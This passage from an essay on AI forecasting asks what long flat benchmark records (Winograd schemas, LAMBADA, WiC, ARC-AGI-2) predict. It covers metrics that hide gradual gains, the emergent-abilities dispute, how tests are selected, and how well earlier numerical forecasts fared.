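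The result depends on the assumed rates. If researchers had a 30% chance of finding the missing ingredient each year, the probability that the problem is deep would rise to 92% after seven flat years. A long record with real effort behind it can therefore rule out an easy fix. But other kinds of evidence can count for much more. At the original rates, an observation three times as likely when one ingredient is missing as when the problem is deep would cancel eleven flat years. ELMo's improvement on six different tasks, reported in early 2018, may be such an observation.

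### Scores that hide gradual gains

Some scores stay low while the ability underneath them improves. Suppose an answer has five words and a system gets each one right with probability *p*. If the words are independent, the expected exact-match score is *p*⁵:

| Probability for each word | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 3% | 8% | 17% | 33% | 59% |

The first step in *p* adds 5 points to the score and the last adds 26. Someone who saw only the first two scores would probably conclude that the system had barely improved, although *p* had already made a quarter of its total rise.

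*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a more general version. A hidden score *z* grows slowly with the size *s* of a model, as in *z* = *a* log *s* + *b*, but the benchmark records only whether *z* exceeds a threshold τ. The result therefore jumps from 0 to 1 when *z* crosses τ, even though *z* increases gradually.

Hidden progress explains a jump on a single question more easily than a jump on a whole test. If 273 questions have widely different thresholds, a slowly rising *z* crosses them one after another, and the average rises slowly too. A sudden rise in the average requires either a sudden rise in *z* or questions with similar thresholds. LAMBADA's filter produced similar thresholds by removing every passage on which the language models of 2016 were close to the answer. Winograd schemas had no such filter, so hidden progress explains their jump less convincingly.

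### The dispute over emergent abilities

The question of what flat scores predict arose again, on a larger scale, after GPT-3. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On three-digit addition and similar problems, for example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, while the 13-billion-parameter version did much better.

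Word in Context, whose history closely resembles that of the Winograd schemas, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one worked example in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. OpenAI suggested that GPT-3's left-to-right design might be the cause, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model later beat chance with much the same design as GPT-3, while a 62-billion-parameter version trained with about an eighth of the compute did not. Greater scale was therefore enough to end the flat record, without the change in design that researchers had suspected was needed.

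Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many such jumps come from the choice of metric. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they replotted the results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves, but acknowledged that some discontinuities could be real.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, they found that larger models gave the right answers higher probabilities even while accuracy stayed near chance. But they could not predict from this at what size accuracy would start to rise. They also pointed out that jumps occur on multiple-choice tests, which do not require a model to get a long answer entirely right.

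Later experiments support each side in part. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two large multiple-choice exams at points throughout pretraining. It measured accuracy, the probability of the correct option, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. All three began to improve only after the model's pretraining loss fell below a certain level, so the turning point appeared even on the continuous measures. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), networks trained on addition from different random starting points fell into separate clusters of better and worse results, again on a continuous measure. If that also holds for larger models, one failed training run near the turning point is poor evidence that the method doesn't work.

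*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a study that attributes language models' supposed new abilities to memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes whether these abilities appear suddenly as contested.

For a forecaster, the two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Schaeffer and his colleagues showed that it is worth checking finer-grained measures for improvement before accuracy rises, but Wei and colleagues showed that such improvement may not indicate when models will solve the test.

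### Tests chosen because systems fail them

Researchers choose benchmarks partly for their difficulty. Charlie Ortiz, an organiser of the Winograd Schema Challenge, recalled in an interview for IEEE Spectrum's *Winograd Schema Challenge Results* that specialists in commonsense reasoning had met in Cyprus to look for a good challenge problem. A problem that programs could already solve would not have qualified. The LAMBADA and ARC Challenge teams went further and removed questions that existing systems could answer.

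A test built from questions that existing systems fail starts with a low score by construction, and the low score partly reflects which systems the builders used. TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are truthful, is a later example. Its builders chose questions to make GPT-3 models fail, and Wei and colleagues note that no GPT-3 model of any size scored above chance. But the largest model in DeepMind's Gopher series scored more than 20% above chance.

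Selection continues after release, because researchers lose interest in solved tests. Suppose researchers publish ten tests every year, of which five are solved after one year and five after five years. At any moment, about 5 quick tests and 25 slow ones will be unsolved. Slow tests make up half of all those published but 83% of those people are still working on. A survey of open problems in early 2018 would therefore have made language understanding look more resistant to progress than the full list of tests, which included bAbI and SQuAD, would have.

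### Forecasts made before the jump

Few people made numerical forecasts for these tests in advance. The closest example is Metaculus' *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge* (2016), a question on a public forecasting site about whether the 2018 contest would bring significant progress. Between December 2016 and February 2018, 72 forecasters gave this a 33% chance. Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous, presumably because the contest did not take place. Scores on the standard set had hardly moved by then, and if the answer is therefore taken as "no", the forecast's squared error is 0.33² = 0.11, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

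In June 2018, the Metaculus user Anthony (2018) asked about the next contest in *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI*. The question stayed open until May 2020, so the published median of 88.7% probably dates from after RoBERTa's result, which would explain its apparent accuracy. This question was also resolved as ambiguous.

Yudkowsky reports a bolder forecast from a conference, where he asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. One panellist named Winograd schemas and was "quite confident" that scores would not reach 80% or 90%, whatever techniques people used. Yudkowsky wrote his essay in 2017, with about a year left before the deadline. He mentions a result of up to 70% from soon after the panel, presumably on a different selection of questions. On the standard set,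 the best score at the end of 2018 was about 64%, so the panellist was right. The best score passed 80% roughly a year after the deadline.

The largest set of forecasts comes from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), which asked machine learning researchers when various tasks would become feasible. None of the 32 narrow tasks is one of the tests described above, but several involve language. Levermore (2023) checked the median forecasts in February 2023:

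| Task | Years until a 50% chance, from 2016 | Done by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer factual questions better than experts | 5 | Yes |
| Answer open-ended questions well | 10 | Yes |
| Write good Python code | 10 | Yes |
| Translate as well as bilingual people | 7 | No |
| Write a high school essay that gets high marks | 7 | No |
| Fold laundry as well as people | 5.5 | No |
| Win at Angry Birds | 4 | No |

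The researchers predicted the number of advances well. Levermore estimated that they expected about 9 of the 32 tasks to be done, and he counted 10 that were. They were less accurate about which tasks, since text generation and coding advanced faster than they had expected, and games and robotics more slowly.

The researchers' Brier score was 0.21, where 0 is perfect. Someone who knew only that 10 of the 32 tasks would be done, and gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21 (0.3125 × 0.6875). Levermore's method is somewhat unfair to the researchers, because he rounded most probabilities down to 10% or 50%. He also had to judge whether some tasks were done. The phrasing of the questions changed the answers too. The researchers' median answer was that AI would have an even chance of producing a top-forty song in ten years, but when asked for the probability within ten years, they gave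 27.5%.

### How common flat-then-steep records are

To see how often records behave like the Winograd one, Ott and colleagues collected scores for 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision. They then used a clustering algorithm to sort 1,079 records by shape:

| Shape | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then a plateau | 378 | 35% |
| Little progress, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

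Large improvements on language benchmarks clustered slightly in 2018 and 2019. Ott and colleagues conclude that benchmark progress is hard to predict and prone to sudden bursts.

The 22% is not the chance that a flat record will break, because the sample includes only records with at least five new best results over at least a year and so leaves out tests on which scores never improved. Ott and colleagues also rescaled every record to the same range, which makes a late rise from 90% to 92% look as large as one from 50% to 90%. They estimate that their database contained only about a third of all record-setting papers.

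Akhtar and colleagues examined how well 60 current language benchmarks still separate the best models. They compare the gap between the first and fifth model with its standard error, SE:

saturation index = exp(−[(*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE]²)

An index near 1 means the gap could easily be noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were rated highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7.

Akhtar and colleagues warn that a high saturation index doesn't mean models have mastered the task. Suppose the five best systems score between 54% and 58% on the 273 Winograd questions. The formula uses the square root of the number of questions as the effective size of the test, which gives SE = 0.17 and an index of 0.95. If the systems score between 94% and 98%, the index is only 0.71. The test therefore counts as more saturated when the systems are close to guessing than when they have nearly solved it. Akhtar and colleagues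 call the near-guessing case stagnation, and say that new kinds of model, such as those built for reasoning or for using tools, can end it.

Neither study counts how many tests had rising scores within two years after several years of flat ones. An observer in 2018 would have needed that count to estimate how likely a flat record was to continue.

### ARC-AGI-2

The same pattern recurred much faster on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (unrelated to the Allen Institute's ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the system has to work out the rule and produce the missing grid. The best score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 84.6% in February 2026.

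Several features of the Winograd record reappear here. Chollet and his colleagues designed the new version to resist the methods of the time, and scores improved with a new kind of model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. The scoring also hides partial progress, because every cell of the grid must be right. If a grid has 100 cells and errors are independent, raising the accuracy for each cell from 99% to 99.9% raises the score from 37% to 90%. This example exaggerates the effect, because real errors are not independent, and a system that finds the rule usually gets the whole grid right.

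ARC-AGI-2 was only two months old in May 2025, so it had a low starting score rather than a flat record. The long wait was for progress on the first version, from 2019. Only four people made forecasts on Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85% on Francois*. The median forecast for a score of 85% on that version was July 2026, with a quarter of the probability before late June 2025. The question resolved in December 2024.

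Forecasters did better when they predicted results only a few months ahead and the methods allowed were fixed. In *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize*, Good Judgment Open asked forecasters to predict the winning score in the 2025 ARC Prize contest, whose entrants could not use the large commercial models. The forecasters gave a 54% probability to a score between 20% and 30%, and the winner scored in that range. Three months later, a commercial model scored 84.6% outside the contest, so the contest forecast was a poor guide to what the best AI systems could do.

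### Limits that last

These cases are arguably hand-picked, since people write histories of tests that were solved suddenly and seldom of those where progress stayed flat. As a counterexample, researchers in the 2016 survey gave even odds that AI would fold laundry as well as people within five and a half years, and Levermore found that it still could not a year after that. Some records also level off because of errors in the test itself, as on SQuAD 2.0.

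From the flat Winograd record, an observer in early 2018 could have predicted with some confidence that more work on the existing methods would not solve the schemas. The record was much weaker evidence about methods that nobody had tried on them. The systems that Kocijan and colleagues credit with passing 90% were fine-tuned transformers, which did not use handwritten rules or web searches.

Several other signs can help to tell a missing ingredient from a deep problem:

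| Sign that one ingredient may be missing | What was visible by early 2018 |
|---|---|
| A continuous measure improves while accuracy stays flat | The best language model's perplexity had fallen from 51 to 30 in 2016 |
| One new method raises scores on many other tests | ELMo had improved six tasks, though schemas were not among them |
| The same questions become easier in another format | LAMBADA scores had risen from near zero to 49%, but nobody had tried this with schemas |
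| Few teams have made a serious attempt | The Winograd contest had four entrants |

All of these signs can mislead. Perplexity improved for years without much effect on RTE, and every size of GPT-3 scored at chance on WiC. But they would at least have given someone a reason to try an existing language model on the Winograd schemas, as Trinh and Le did in June 2018. An observer who tested their book-trained LSTM a few months earlier would have found it about two standard errors above chance. That would have justified watching for further progress, but hardly expecting 90% accuracy by the end of 2019.
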